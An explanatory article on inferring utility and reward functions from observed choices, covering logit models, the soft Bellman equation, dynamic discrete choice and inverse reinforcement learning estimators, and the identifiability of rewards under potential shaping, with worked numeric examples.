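# Learning Utility Functions for Artificial Agents from Behaviour, Including Concern for Others

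## What does it mean to learn a utility function from behaviour?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. Someone who likes tea better than coffee, and coffee better than nothing, might have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. An observer can see what the person chooses but not these numbers, so learning a utility function from behaviour means working backwards from the choices to numbers that would explain them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions several professions that do this: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert pilots and drivers to build machines that fly or drive as well as they do.

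Many tasks that engineers want machines to do come without a score. Chess has one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that maximise it by playing against themselves have overtaken the best human players. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cleaning a table, for which nobody knows what score to write down. An entry on utility extraction at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives a safety reason for learning utility functions: a very capable machine might pursue goals that differ from people's own, and human values are hard to specify by hand.

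### One menu and one unknown weight

Suppose a person can take $10 and leave a stranger nothing, or take $7 and give the stranger $7. Write the two options as ($10, $0) and ($7, $7), with the chooser's own payoff first, and suppose that the person's utility has the form

utility = own payoff + w × other's payoff.

The only unknown is w, the altruism weight. The first option is worth 10 whatever w is. The second option, the equal split, is worth 7 + 7w, which is 7w − 3 more than the first. For a person with w = 0, choosing the equal split means a loss of $3. The equal split is the better option when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

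If people always took the better option, watching this person would reveal only which side of 0.43 their weight lies on. But people who face the same menu twice do not always choose the same way, and an observer needs some rule for how often a chooser will take the worse option. The usual one is the logit choice rule, which machine learning researchers call softmax. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(k × utility), where k is the precision. At k = 0 the choice is random, and as k grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options only the gap in utility matters:

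P(equal split) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(7w − 3))).

Suppose the person chooses the equal split 73% of the time, and k is fixed at 1. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, which is close to e, so 7w − 3 ≈ 1 and w ≈ 4/7, or about 0.57. This person behaves as though a dollar for the stranger were worth the same as 57 cents for themselves.

That answer depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. With k = 2, the same 73% would give w = 0.5. Someone who doesn't care about the stranger's money but is uncomfortable being ahead could also produce 73%, as could someone who suspects the experimenter is watching.

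The term w × other's payoff, worth 4 in the equal split, is the person's social utility, the part of their utility that depends on other people's outcomes. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, used "social utility function" for the whole formula, including the person's own payoff, and estimated it from how satisfied people said they would be with various outcomes of a dispute. How people felt about getting more than the other party depended strongly on whether they liked that party, but their dislike of getting less did not. So it seems unwise to treat a number like 0.57 as fixed across a person's relationships.

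*Social Preferences* (2022), a set of lecture slides, uses a broader definition that also includes utility that depends on other people's motives and beliefs. "Social utility" sometimes means the good of society as a whole, but as the term is used here, even a spiteful person with a negative w, who would pay to make the stranger poorer, has a social utility.

### Where the randomness comes from

The psychologists who first wrote down models of this kind, Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959, treated choice itself as random. The economist Daniel McFadden gave the logit rule a different interpretation in 1974. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains, McFadden's choosers always take what is best for them, but the analyst is uncertain what they will choose because some of what matters to them is hidden. A random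 utility model therefore divides utility into a part the analyst can see and a hidden part, which the analyst treats as a random draw. If the hidden parts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choice probabilities follow the logit rule exactly. The precision k is then inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden part.

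Machine learning researchers derive the same formula another way, by assuming that the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that this version and the economists' version, when their scales are matched, imply the same probabilities for everything an observer could record. Rawat and Rust find the bonus puzzling as an explanation of human behaviour, since it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own behaviour is.

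Choice data cannot show which explanation is right, but the answer matters to anyone who wants to act on the estimate. A helpful machine should correct the 27% of choices that were selfish if they were mistakes, but leave them alone if the person had reasons that day which the observer could not see.

The logit rule also has a known flaw, which is that it keeps the odds between any two options the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose the person gets a third option, again $7 each but paid by cheque instead of cash. With w and k as before, the rule raises the combined chance of an equal split from 73% to 84% and lowers the chance of the selfish option from 27% to 16%. Yet someone who wants the $10 has no reason to switch just because the equal split can now be paid in two ways. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Gerard Debreu with pointing out the problem in 1960,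 and McFadden and others later built versions that allow for close substitutes. The plain rule is still used largely because it is easy to compute.

### Decisions that unfold over time

The $10 choice is a single decision, whereas driving across a city involves a series of decisions in which each turn determines which turns come next. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, but AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences still deals mostly with single-step decisions.

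A sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process, has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function gives the utility gained at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent maximises the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

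*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise in which a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. It receives −1 in every square until it reaches a resting square, where the reward is 0. Suppose the grid is a corridor, the robot starts three squares from the resting square, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight there gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If the robot first takes one step the wrong way, the trip takes five moves and gives about −4.10. These totals are the values of the two first moves, written Q. In a sequential problem the logit rule applies to Q, and with k = 1 the robot sets off in the right direction 80% of the time.

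Both first moves earn the same immediate reward, −1, so immediate rewards alone can't explain why the robot favours one direction. To infer a reward from sequential behaviour, an observer has to work out where each action was likely to lead, and usually has to assume that the agent expected the same.

John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of this kind in 1987, and economists call the result dynamic discrete choice. The engineer Rudolf Kalman had asked a version of the question about control systems in 1964. Computer scientists came to the problem separately from economists and call it inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) developed three algorithms for inferring a reward from a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for a good policy given a reward. They wanted to help machines acquire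 skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. They recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour; for example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

### Inferring preferences and copying behaviour

A more direct way to make a machine act like a person is to record what the person does in each situation and train the machine to do the same. Computer scientists call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. It does not assume that the person was maximising anything, and it resembles what economists call reduced-form work, which summarises behaviour without inferring what anybody wanted.

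Learning a utility function is more useful than copying behaviour when the situation changes. Someone who copies the chooser in the $10 example learns only that the chooser takes the equal split 73% of the time. If the equal split drops to ($6, $6), they can't tell from that frequency how far to adjust. With w = 0.57 and k = 1, the utility function values the equal split at about 9.43, against 10 for the alternative, so the chance that the chooser takes it falls to 36%.

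A structural model derives choices from explicitly specified preferences, beliefs and a decision rule, with parameters estimated from data. An analyst can therefore change the available options while holding the preferences fixed. Low and Meghir, in *The use of structural models in econometrics*, see the main benefit in the analysis of policies that nobody has tried yet. For example, Denmark's tax on new cars has been very high for so long that historical data provide little basis for predicting the effect of cutting it. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and calculated that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions.

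McFadden ran an early test of such predictions on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system, while it was still under construction. As McFadden recounts in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers, estimated how they weighed things like cost and waiting time, and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But the close match overstates how good the model was. McFadden concedes that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Field experiments can give cleaner evidence. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), where a model estimated on the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

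The argument for machines is similar. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. But an estimated reward function may not transfer. Suppose a driver in a city brakes often. The driver may dislike speed, or may expect pedestrians to step out. If the real reason is pedestrians, an estimate that attributes the braking to a dislike of speed will still fit the city data well, but a car using it will crawl along an empty country road. Rawat and Rust likewise say of self-driving cars that an estimate can break down in a new place, just as a copied policy does, when it fails to separate preferences from the surroundings in which people acted.

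### Two uses for an estimate

An artificial agent can use an estimate such as w = 0.57 as its own objective or as its model of the people it deals with. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a learned reward can be used to train a policy, and it can also help an agent work out what others are trying to do and plan around them.

A learned utility function can serve as a machine's objective. A machine that divides money on the person's behalf could maximise "my user's payoff + 0.57 × the stranger's payoff". It would choose the equal split, which scores 11, over the alternative, which scores 10. Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used the result to recommend routes. Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

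For the second use, suppose the machine is the stranger. It can take a guaranteed $5 or let the person choose between ($10, $0) and ($7, $7), where the second amount goes to the machine. Since the person picks the equal split 73% of the time, letting them choose earns the machine 0.73 × $7, or $5.11, on average. A machine that cares only about its own money will therefore let them choose, using an accurate estimate of the person's altruism without being altruistic itself. Self-driving cars need a model of this second kind, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes work that infers human drivers' objectives to predict how they will drive.

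People seem to do something similar with each other, often on very little evidence. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum told participants that John had picked a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days. They then asked whether he should take five days of each or eight beach days and two cruise days. They asked 480 people questions like this and compared the answers with utility formulas that each had one unknown weight, combined with the logit rule. Participants appeared to notice when two goods are useful only together, like a bicycle frame and its wheels. But crude rules of thumb, such as taking the bundle with the most of what John seemed to like, matched the answers about as well as the utility formulas did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people attend to how goods combine than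 that they calculate anyone's utility.

The precision k also matters differently for the two uses. A machine that predicts the person needs k, because the person will keep making the selfish pick 27% of the time and a plan that ignores this will go wrong. When a machine acts for the person instead, it will normally drop k and take the better option every time, which is reasonable only if the selfish picks were mistakes.

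## How are utility functions estimated from choices?

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the person in the $10 example faces that menu 100 times and takes the equal split 73 times. If P is the probability of the equal split under the logit rule, the log-likelihood is

log L = 73 log P + 27 log(1 − P).

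The likelihood peaks at P = 0.73. But P depends on the precision k and the altruism weight w only through k(7w − 3), so the data determine only that this product is about 1. The pairs (k, w) = (1, 0.57), (2, 0.50) and (0.5, 0.71) fit equally well. Choices from this menu therefore can't distinguish a very generous but erratic person from a less generous but more consistent one, even with a thousand more rounds.

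A second menu will. Let the person choose between ($10, $0) and ($7, $3). The gap in utility between the second option and the first is now 3w − 3, and the three pairs predict that the person will take the second option about 22%, 5% and 39% of the time. If the person takes it 22 times out of 100, the log-odds from the two menus give two equations,

k(7w − 3) = 0.99 and k(3w − 3) = −1.27,

and the solution is k ≈ 0.99 and w ≈ 0.57. The standard errors are about 0.03 for w and 0.15 for k, so 200 choices are enough to learn the weight fairly well but leave the precision much less certain.

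With more menus there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer has to search for the values of k and kw that maximize the log-likelihood. The search is easy here because k times utility equals k × own payoff + kw × stranger's payoff, which is linear in k and kw, so the log-likelihood has a single peak. Its slope with respect to kw is the total the stranger actually received minus the total predicted under the current guess. If the stranger received more than predicted, the computer raises kw.

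This fit assumes that one person made all the choices. If they came from 100 people, 73 of whom always split equally and 27 of whom never do, the same fit would describe two consistent groups as one erratic person. Repeated choices by each person would distinguish these cases. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) develops an estimator for sequences of choices by people who differ in ways the analyst cannot see.

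The $10 example also has a natural unit of utility, which is one dollar of one's own. Many reward functions have no such unit, so doubling every reward while halving k doesn't change the predicted choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the usual practice of setting k to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This also shortens the formulas for sequential choices.

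### The smooth Bellman equation

In a sequence of choices, Q(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of being there. If the agent always took the action with the highest Q, V would be that highest Q, and this would be the ordinary Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. When choices are partly random, V needs a different formula, and the two fields derive it differently.

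In the economists' version, the agent sees each action's hidden shock just before choosing, so V is the average value of the best total of Q plus shock. With Gumbel shocks, the chance that one action's total is below x is exp(−exp(−(x − Q))). The best total is below x only if every total is, so these chances multiply, and the product is exp(−exp(−(x − log Σ exp Q))). That is another Gumbel distribution, with its centre moved to log Σ exp Q. If the shocks average zero, it follows that

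V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a.

For example, the robot's two possible first moves in the corridor had values of −2.71 and −4.10. The formula gives V = −2.49, slightly higher than the better move's −2.71, because a shock sometimes makes the other move better.

In the machine learning version, the agent picks the probabilities P(a) that maximise the average of Q plus the bonus for variety, which is the entropy −Σ P(a) log P(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, makes P(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the logit rule. Substituting those probabilities into the objective gives log Σ exp Q(s, a) again. In the corridor, the robot mixes its moves 80 to 20, so the average Q is −2.99, the entropy bonus is 0.50, and the total is again −2.49.

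Both versions therefore lead to the same equation, which economists call the smoothed Bellman equation and machine learning researchers the soft one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of log Σ exp Q(s′, a′).

Kang completes the proof of equivalence by showing that only one Q satisfies the equation. If two different guesses for Q are put into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. The right-hand side returns a solution unchanged, so the gap between two solutions would stay the same. Because γ is less than 1, this is possible only if the gap is zero. A given reward function therefore implies one Q and one set of choice probabilities in both versions.

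By the same argument, starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly solves the equation. This is slow when γ is close to 1. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) uses a daily discount factor of 0.9997 for a grocery store, and at that value halving the error can take about 2,300 rounds.

### Rust's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust looked for the costs that would explain when a manager named Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. Replacing an engine is expensive, but it lowers costs in later periods because old engines cost more to maintain. The problem is now the standard test for estimators of sequential choice.

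Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use a simulated version with simple numbers. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. In each period the manager either pays a maintenance cost equal to the mileage, after which the mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, or pays 5 for a new engine and starts the next period at mileage 1. The discount factor is 0.95. Solving the smooth Bellman equation for these costs gives the following behaviour:

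| Mileage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of replacement | 9.3% | 27.3% | 54.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% |

At mileage 3, maintenance costs 3 and a new engine costs 5, so a manager who thought only about the current period would replace the engine 12% of the time. An analyst who applied the one-off logit rule to the actual replacement rate of 54% would conclude that a new engine costs about 2.8.

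Rust's nested fixed-point method avoids this mistake by solving the manager's whole problem for every guess of the two costs. For each guess, the computer solves the smooth Bellman equation, works out the replacement probability at each mileage, and adds up the log probabilities of the manager's actual decisions. It then adjusts the guess to raise that sum and repeats the process. The analyst also needs the transition probabilities, here the chances of each rise in mileage, and usually estimates them from the same records.

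The result is a true maximum likelihood estimate, which in large samples is as precise as any estimator can be if the model is right. The drawback is computing time. Rawat and Rust note that the fast solvers need only a few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. A model that tracks only a bus's mileage has 20 states. A model with ten variables of 20 values each would have about 10 trillion, too many for any computer to solve the problem exactly even once.

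In 2012, Su and Judd proposed treating Q as an extra set of unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint, so that the equation has to hold only at the end of the search. This looked much faster than the nested method at first, but according to Rawat and Rust, most of the advantage disappeared once researchers gave the nested method a fast solver too.

### Hotz and Miller's two steps

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the choices themselves contain much of the information about the future that Rust's method computes. The logit rule and the formula for V together imply that

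V(s) = Q(s, a) − log P(a | s)

for any action a. A replaced engine has the same future whatever the mileage of the old one, so the Q of replacement is the same in every state. The values of two states therefore differ only by the logs of their replacement rates. A bus at mileage 1 is worth log(54.0 / 9.3), or 1.76, more than a bus at mileage 3.

These differences are enough to calculate both costs by hand, without solving the manager's decision problem. If the manager keeps the engine at mileage 1, the bus moves to mileage 2, 3, 4 or 5. Those states are worth 1.81 less on average than mileage 1, or 1.72 less after discounting. The manager still favours keeping the engine, with log-odds of log(90.7 / 9.3) = 2.28, so maintenance must be cheaper than replacement by 2.28 + 1.72 = 4. The same calculation at mileage 2 gives a difference of 3. Maintenance therefore costs 1 per unit of mileage, and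 a new engine costs 5.

Few decisions erase the effects of the past as completely as replacing an engine does. In general, the analyst first estimates the choice frequencies and transition probabilities, then computes the future value they imply by solving a set of linear equations. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage and a replacement charge, the analyst has to do this only once, and can then fit an ordinary logit model with the results as extra variables. Oğuz and Bray point out that two-step methods avoid repeated solving only for such weighted sums, although economists commonly believe that they always avoid it. With a more flexible reward function, the analyst must solve linear equations again for each new guess at the parameters.

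The method also depends on frequencies that may be very noisy. In one of Kang and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 buses, the recorded decisions include only one case of keeping the engine at mileage 8 and none at mileage 9 or 10, where the estimated log-odds would be infinite. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira found a remedy in 2002. After the second step, the analyst uses the estimated costs to compute smoother choice probabilities, replaces the raw frequencies with them and repeats the step. If this process converges, it gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood on the choices, usually with less computing than Rust's method.

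### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the same model in 2008 by starting from problems with early inverse reinforcement learning. Those methods were used to find a reward under which the demonstrator's policy scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features never cover everything the demonstrator cared about.

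Their method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starts with totals, which for the bus manager would be the discounted sum of the mileages at which the manager kept an engine and the discounted number of replacements. Many policies would produce the same totals. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that it assumes the least beyond what the data require. Solving this constrained problem involves attaching a multiplier to each total, and these multipliers are the weights in a reward function. The resulting policy is the logit rule applied to the Q of the smooth Bellman equation.

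The algorithm solves that equation backwards for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forwards to predict the totals, and compares them with the observed totals. If it predicts too many replacements, it raises the replacement cost. The same rule raised kw when the stranger received more than predicted, and the resulting estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate. Like Rust's method, the algorithm needs known transition probabilities and must solve the equation again for each new set of weights.

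The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole histories, including the randomness of the environment, so it was biased towards risky actions whose outcomes vary a lot. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. They had tried the 2008 version on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data held back from the estimation.

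### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it on the observed choices. After the first $10 menu, the probability would lie along the curve k(7w − 3) = 1, and the prior would determine which part of the curve is most likely. Choices from the second menu would concentrate the probability near k = 1 and w = 0.57. The resulting distribution is more informative than a single best estimate when there are few data, though with only one menu the estimate of w depends largely on the analyst's prior.

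Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their algorithm takes a random walk through reward functions, visiting each in proportion to its updated probability and computing Q for each one it considers. They used the logit rule with the ordinary Bellman equation, so their agent makes mistakes but plans as if it will make none later. The robot's values of −2.71 and −4.10 were calculated on the same assumption.

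Two groups of economists published Bayesian methods for the smooth version in 2009. Imai, Jain and Ching improved Q a little at each step of the random search instead of solving for it completely. These methods require a long simulation, but they can also drop the assumption that hidden shocks are independent over time. This matters if, for example, a mechanic's private doubts about an engine last for months.

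### Problems too large to solve

When the states are images or text, there are too many to list, so nobody can estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other. Adversarial methods avoid this problem by training two neural networks against each other. One generates behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish it from the recorded behaviour. Ho and Ermon's 2016 version imitates well but does not yield a reward function, because when the imitation is perfect, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of behaviour and gives every action the same score.

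Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split the discriminator's score into a reward and a term for the value of the agent's state. They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant by disabling two of its legs. The policy from Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, but an agent trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this result holds only when each action has one possible outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. The second condition excludes the bus manager, who pays for an action. Training can also be unstable, and the standard algorithm cannot learn from past records alone because it must keep trying out its current policy in the environment.

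Temporal-difference methods can use recorded choices. In a 2025 article, Adusumilli and Eckardt kept Hotz and Miller's two steps but replaced the average over possible next states with the next state that actually occurred. Random variation in these states averages out over many observations, so the analyst doesn't have to model the transitions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) combines similar updates with simulated future paths. Both approaches still assume that people correctly foresaw what their actions would lead to.

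Updates of this kind can also move further and further from the right answer, as a two-state example from Kang shows. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. Suppose the analyst's formula always makes state 2 worth twice as much as state 1, and 99% of the data come from state 1. If the current guesses are 1 and 2, state 1's value of 1 is below the discounted value of the next state, 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises the guesses. This widens the gap, so the guesses grow forever, even though the formula could have given the right answer, 0. Adusumilli and Eckardt's second method holds the next state's value fixed during each round of fitting, which is more stable but still does not guarantee the right answer.

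### Recent estimators

Much of the work since 2025 aims to represent the reward or Q with a neural network while avoiding the computing time of Rust's method and the instability of temporal-difference updates.

Oğuz and Bray solve the linear equations in advance, so they do not have to compute the value of the future in every state for each guess. They test the model on random weighted sums of its equations, using slightly more sums than there are parameters. For each sum, they can rewrite the contribution of the future as a weighted sum of immediate utilities, with weights that do not depend on the guess. The computer finds these weights once, and then testing a new guess takes only simple arithmetic.

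Oğuz and Bray tested their method on simulated data from a grocery store whose inventory costs varied irregularly with demand and stock. With 5,400 states, the preparation took 872 seconds and each search about 20 seconds, while a search with Rust's method took five days on average. Analysts need to run many searches because a neural network gives the likelihood many false peaks. With every method, at least 80% of searches ended with an error at least 50% above the lowest error for the same set-up. Oğuz and Bray calculate that an analyst needs at least 21 random starting points, which would take about 22 minutes with their method and over 100 days of computing with Rust's. Their method was not more accurate. In a smaller version with 540 states, its best estimate explained 97.3% of the variation in costs, against 98.2% for Rust's. They also prove that a second-stage refinement is as precise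 as maximum likelihood in large samples, if the transition probabilities are given.

Kang and colleagues go further with GLADIUS, an algorithm that doesn't need transition probabilities. It trains a network for Q with two penalties, one for predicting the choices badly and one for violating the smooth Bellman equation at a single action whose reward the analyst already knows. A second network estimates the average value of the next state. Without this second network, the algorithm would square the error from one observed next state and so treat random variation in the next state as a mistake in Q.

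With 1,000 simulated buses, GLADIUS's estimated rewards were off by 0.52% on average. Rust's method was off by 0.71%, even though it had the correct formula for the costs and the true transition probabilities. This comparison favours GLADIUS because the average is over the recorded decisions, nearly all of which were at low mileages. At mileage 10, where the true reward is −10, GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and Rust's method −10.12. More impressively, GLADIUS's error rose only to about 11% when Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables, a problem to which Rust's method could not be applied. A network trained only to copy the manager gave rewards that were off by 72%, though copying generally matched or slightly beat GLADIUS at imitating the expert in three standard control tasks.

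The methods differ mainly in what they require and how often they must solve the decision problem:

| Method | Transition probabilities | Solving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Needed | For every guess | Number of states |
| Hotz and Miller | Needed | Once, if the reward is a weighted sum | Noisy frequencies |
| Maximum entropy | Needed | For every guess | Number of states |
| Bayesian | Needed | For every draw, fully or in part | Long simulations |
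| Adversarial | Not needed, but the policy must run | Continual policy training | Unstable training |
| Temporal-difference | Not needed | None | Updates can diverge |
| Oğuz and Bray | Needed | Once, in advance | Many false peaks |
| Kang and colleagues | Not needed | None | Must know one action's reward |

### How certain is the estimate?

Kang and colleagues prove that the statistical part of the error in Q shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the true Q. An analyst can't use this result to work out how far off a particular estimate might be. Textbook standard errors were enough for the two $10 menus, but they are not valid for most neural network estimates. Such networks smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and the smoothing introduces a bias that the usual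 formulas don't account for.

Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this by calculating how small errors in the estimated choice probabilities and transitions would affect the final quantity, then using the data to remove that effect. The remaining error is approximately normal and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which is enough for a valid confidence interval in large samples. The quantity could be the long-run reward from a different policy, or from the agent's own best response if some actions were no longer available. Their method allows a reward function of any shape, but it assumes that people follow the logit rule and that the discount factor is known. If people choose in some other way, even a narrow interval can miss the true value.

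## Can behaviour single out one utility function?

Suppose an observer could watch one person forever, and so learn the exact probability of every action in every state. Economists say the person's reward function is identified if such data would single it out. Without further assumptions it is not identified, even if the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the precision.

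Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show by counting why behaviour does not single out one reward function. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only 2 independent numbers per state, or 20 in all. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

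### Two rewards, one set of choices

With k = 1, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their Qs. Adding the same number to the Q of every action in a state therefore leaves the choices unchanged. A transformation called potential shaping does exactly this. It assigns a number φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward r with

r + γφ(next state) − φ(state).

In the smooth Bellman equation, the value of each next state then falls by φ(next state). Once discounted, this fall is cancelled by the added γφ(next state), so the Q of every action falls by only φ(state).

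For example, suppose a traveller wakes each morning either at home or at the coast, and decides whether to stay or go to the other place. The traveller gets a utility of 1 for each day that starts at the coast and 0 for each day that starts at home. Travelling itself doesn't affect utility, and the discount factor is 0.9. Since the same two destinations are available from both places, waking up at the coast is worth 1 more than waking up at home, or 0.9 when discounted by one day. The traveller therefore chooses the coast with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71%, wherever they are.

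Now set φ to 0 at home and 10 at the coast:

| | Stay at home | Go to the coast | Stay at the coast | Return home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The second reward describes someone who gets nothing from staying in either place but loves the trip out and hates the trip back. For this person, waking up at the coast is worth 9 less than waking up at home. Going to the coast earns 9 now and loses 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 later, which is again a net advantage of 0.9. Both travellers choose the coast 71% of the time, and we can't distinguish them by their behaviour, however long we watch.

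Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind. In Kang's restatement, two reward functions imply the same choice probabilities, for given transitions and discount factor, if and only if they differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues' version is that, whatever values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the choices. If every state is worth 0, the reward for each action is the log of its probability. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, and it fits the choices perfectly but adds no information to a record of what the person did.

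A chooser who never erred would reveal even less. The observer would learn which action is best in each state but not by how much, so any positive reward for that action and zero for the others would fit the behaviour.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants to predict or imitate the traveller in the same environment. It is also harmless after some changes to the environment. If the trip to the coast starts to require a fare, and the observer knows how much the fare reduces utility, both rewards for the trip fall by the same amount. They still differ only by a potential, so they predict the same response.

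A change in where actions lead, however, can separate the two rewards. Suppose the ferry to the coast starts to fail half the time, leaving the traveller at home, while the ferry back stays reliable. Under the first reward, the traveller sets out on 66% of mornings at home and stays on 79% of mornings at the coast. Under the second, if the 9 comes from setting out, the figures are 97% and 11%. This traveller usually goes home from the coast because they can set out again from there, sometimes several mornings in a row.

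If the 9 came from arriving, the two rewards would still give the same predictions. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment when the potential depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But while the ferry was reliable, setting out and arriving always went together, so the observer cannot tell which of them the traveller enjoys. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) includes shaping in a broader result. It shows that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

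Claims about welfare may be wrong even if nothing in the environment changes. Whether it would be kind to carry the sleeping traveller from home to the coast depends on the reward, because they would wake up better off by 1 under the first and worse off by 9 under the second.

### Fixing the reward of one action

The economists' usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in every state. For the anchor, Hotz and Miller's formula V = Q − log P becomes

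V(state) = known reward + γ × average of V(next state) − log P(anchor).

Each state has one such equation, the values are the only unknowns, and the system has exactly one solution. Suppose the observer knows that the reward for staying is 0 at home and 1 at the coast. Then V(home) = 0.9 × V(home) − log 0.289, so V(home) is 12.41, and V(coast) = 1 + 0.9 × V(coast) − log 0.711, so V(coast) is 13.41. The log-odds then give the correct rewards for the two trips, 0 for going and 1 for returning.

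Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The traveller example shows that both are right. An analyst might well assume that staying put is worth 0 everywhere. V(coast) would then be 3.41, and the trips would be worth 9 and −9, which is the second reward. The model would still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its forecast for the unreliable ferry would be badly wrong.

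An anchor is more convincing when outside evidence supports it, such as an invoice showing the price of a new bus engine. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers by Lee and colleagues, which makes the reasonable guess that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a known policy can replace the known action if the policy's average reward is zero in every state.

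The observer could also restrict the form of the reward. If the observer knew that the traveller's reward depended only on where the traveller woke up, they could rule out the second reward, which treats staying at home and leaving home differently. Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial method relies on the same restriction, which is enough only in environments with certain transition dynamics.

### Watching the same preferences in several environments

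An observer can also look for a second environment. Suppose another traveller has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. This less patient traveller would choose the coast 62% of the time under the first reward and 99% of the time under the second, so observing how often they choose it would distinguish the two rewards.

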